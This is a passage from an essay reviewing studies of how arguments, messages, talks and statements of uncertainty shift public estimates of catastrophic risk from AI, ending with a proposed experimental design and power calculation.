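| | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 18% | 30% | 53% |
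| Main poll, without counterarguments (500 people) | 20% | 65% | 15% |

In the main poll, the ten serious arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). This effect is small and could be partly noise. If all 500 people gave both estimates, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to move either way, a gap of at least 25 would appear about 7% of the time.

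The effect of counterarguments looks much larger, but only 40 people saw them, and AI Impacts didn't randomly decide who would. One reader of the results found it embarrassing that counterarguments could reverse the effect so dramatically, and suggested adding a reply to each one. But lowering one's estimate after reading both sides can be rational. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% chance because she has heard that serious people worry about it and assumes they have strong reasons. She then reads one of those reasons together with a good objection. If the case is weaker than she had assumed, she should lower her estimate, even though she has just read an argument for raising it.

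The eleventh argument was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, about an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text that followed said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was the third worst at raising estimates. With around 45 readers per argument, neither ranking is precise, but the compellingness ratings seem to have measured something other than whether the text gave a reason to fear AI. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

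The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It was also the only one built around probabilities, since it reported that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. Its poor result is better evidence about this particular number than about probabilistic arguments in general, because participants' estimates before reading anything averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and trusts the experts should lower their estimate on learning that experts say 5%. A reader of the results made a similar point, and also doubted that the typical person really expects a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The same 5% might alarm someone who had never considered the possibility.

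The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar human processes getting out of hand: people using AI to impose values that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent came next. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Carlsmith's report both rely mainly on this second type of argument.

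Estimates also depended heavily on how participants entered them. Before reading any argument, people who chose from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower estimates than people who used a slider or typed a number. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. If the choice between buttons and a slider can affect answers more than the argument does, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys of P(doom) may not reflect any difference in what people believe.

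### Messages that might move people to act

Campaigners may care less about what people believe than about whether they will sign a petition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would lead people to demand AI regulation. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so they saw each message about three times.

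Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores are relative, so some message has to come last even if people find every message compelling. A person who thinks AI may well kill everyone could still choose the message about jobs as the one most likely to make them write to their representative. The higher score for the jobs message is therefore compatible with fairly widespread worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they have this concern.

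The proposed explanations are that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test did not distinguish these from the simpler explanation that some messages were better written than others. One odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the results for the whole mental health theme. The messages were also too short to contain a chain of premises or a calculation, so the test provides little evidence of how people would respond to either.

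### A text about doom, and a change of wording

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public a longer text. They mainly wanted to know whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". To check whether any text could shift opinions in one sitting, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. This group had 97 people after the researchers excluded those who had failed a reading test.

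After reading the packet, people saw AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. For the effect on society, the results were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. For safety testing, they were about 37 times more probable.

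The results were inconclusive on whether the text changed people's views about losing control of AI, the question closest to existential catastrophe. A frightening text can lower someone's opinion of AI without making them more convinced of the disaster it describes. The text also hardly changed people's views on whether AI would replace human workers, so it did not simply make them agree with every bad or dramatic claim about AI.

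The finding on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so part of the change may come from the difference in questions. The question about AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem.

The study's main comparison is the closest thing to the missing experiment. Another 718 people read about language models or recommendation systems in texts that had the same substance but either used or avoided human terms. The wording made little or no difference on most questions. Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to a text's content than to its style.

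If that also held for deductive and probabilistic arguments, the choice between them might matter less than both camps assume, but the two forms differ in more than style. "Everyone will die" and "there is a 10% chance that everyone will die" are different claims, and readers may respond to them differently just because they understand both.

### An evening at Harvard

The largest belief changes come from a live event. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing is easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after, and 89 of about 180 completed both surveys.

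The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity, and offered seven ranges as answers. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew little about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
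|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. That would fit Nora's case, where a good argument changes nothing because she already knew it. But the groups had started with similar estimates, so greater familiarity had not made people more worried before the event. Alternatively, experts may spot weaknesses that newcomers miss. The evening's results don't show which explanation is right. The bottom row covers only ten people, eight of whom did not change their estimates. If two people change their estimates at random, both will lower them one time in four.

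Respondents also reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who learned a lot that evening may have realized how little they had known and therefore described themselves as a newcomer. This could produce part of the pattern in the table.

The AI Impacts polls give some idea of how much of this change was noise. A similar share of people changed their estimates, 39% at Harvard and 35% in the main poll. But 29 of the 35 people who changed their estimates at Harvard raised them (83%), compared with 57% of those who changed theirs in the poll. An hour of talk and discussion seems to move people in one direction far more consistently than a few lines of text.

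The same effect may not occur elsewhere, for several reasons. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 have no matching second one, and those who left or stopped answering may have been the least impressed. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the share who moved up would fall from 33% to 22%. Participants may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The survey had no comparison group that spent the hour on something else.

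Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in a positive result. However, the paper reports that the experts moved in the other direction, and it lists most of these limitations. If an independent team repeated the survey with other speakers, including a skeptic, the results would be much better evidence.

The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded, so the final 70% is not the audience's overall P(doom). Someone who expects governments to step in could give a much lower overall figure.

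Confidence rose too, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could also be a warning sign, because after one evening with a persuasive speaker, a newcomer has heard more arguments for one side than the other and may not know which objections are missing. Harms thought that a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as its authors had probably made a mistake, and the same may apply to a non-expert who leaves a talk very sure.

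### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experiments on other subjects suggest that audiences generally don't dismiss speakers for admitting uncertainty, provided they express it in numbers. Advocates sometimes fear that audiences will dismiss a speaker who says "10%, but I'm very unsure". If they were right, the deductive framing would have an advantage unrelated to its logic, because "everyone dies" sounds certain.

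van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, in this case from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who had written the report:

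| Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A statement in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, as it should, but didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or the writers. The vague statement reduced both. Across the team's four online experiments, a range did slightly reduce trust in the number, but a statement in words reduced it more than three times as much. In a further experiment with 1,531 readers on the live *BBC News* website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no measurable effect on trust.

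Single words such as "estimated" did not reduce people's trust, but people hardly noticed them. A journalist who writes that a researcher "estimates" a 10% risk has probably not told readers how uncertain the researcher is.

Those figures described the present, and people might judge uncertainty about the future differently. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They told some of 2,309 people in Britain that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. A vague statement of uncertainty again reduced trust in the number, though this time not in the source. In a separate experiment on current hospitalization rates, with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, a range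 slightly reduced trust in the number but not in those who produced it.

The findings aren't entirely consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who were shown a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who were shown a single number.

The difference between a confident speaker and a certain claim helps explain these results. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. They did, however, dislike it when confident-seeming advisers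 qualified their advice with "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

A researcher who confidently says the risk is between 5% and 30% will probably be better received than one who says "I really don't know, but it could be bad", although both are admitting to a great deal of uncertainty.

People may trust a speaker without changing their minds, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people acted on advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a forecast, usually about a sports game, and then saw an adviser's. In most of the studies, they then chose which forecast to submit for a cash bonus. Some participants saw only the adviser's best guess, such as that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the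 total would be between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with a range, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

One possible reason is that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. Someone who had predicted 70 points learns that the adviser thinks this unlikely, while someone who had predicted 50 learns that their guess is plausible. If the same happens with AI, a range of 5% to 30% should have more effect on a person who had said 0.01% than on one who had said 20%. Given a single figure of 15%, both might conclude that they are wrong.

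All of this evidence comes from topics on which people accept that experts have data. Participants in the sports studies were forecasting games to be played within days, and the adviser was usually a statistical model. Critics such as Shendruk doubt that anyone has comparable expertise on extinction by AI. The ranges tested were also modest. The top of the COVID-19 forecast was about three times the bottom, while Carlsmith's low and high estimates, about 0.1% and 40%, differ by a factor of 400. None of these experiments can rule out that an audience would conclude from so wide a range that the speaker knows nothing.

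### What a direct test would need

Carlsmith has already written much of the material, including the shorter and reversed versions of his argument, which he added partly to counter framing effects. An experimenter could randomly assign people to one of four texts:

1. Carlsmith's six premises, followed by the conclusion and no numbers.
2. The same premises with his 2021 credences and their product, 5%.
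3. The same premises with blanks, in which readers write their own conditional probabilities and multiply them.
4. A text of the same length on a harmless subject.

The results on expert opinion in the AI Impacts polls are a reason to separate the second text from the third. If people start at 24% and then read "5%", that number may lower their estimates regardless of what they think of step-by-step arguments. The harmless text would show how much estimates drift when people answer the same question twice. Everyone should estimate the probability that the same event will happen by the same date, and should do so before reading, immediately afterward and a month later. Separate questions should cover how compelling people found the text and how much they trusted its author.

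Such a test would have to be larger than most of the studies so far. Suppose changes in individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two texts at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² = 392 people,

or nearly 1,600 for all four. Field had about 22 readers per passage, and AI Impacts had about 45 per argument.

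The experimenter could check whether a text had misled people without knowing the true risk. After the final estimate, each participant would say how likely it is that all six premises are true, and how likely catastrophe is if at least one is false. Someone who answers 30% and 10% should give an overall estimate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. If people with those answers typically say 60% after reading the premises without numbers, that text has made them more confident of catastrophe than their own answers justify. If they typically say 10% after multiplying, the calculation has made them less worried than their answers imply they should be.
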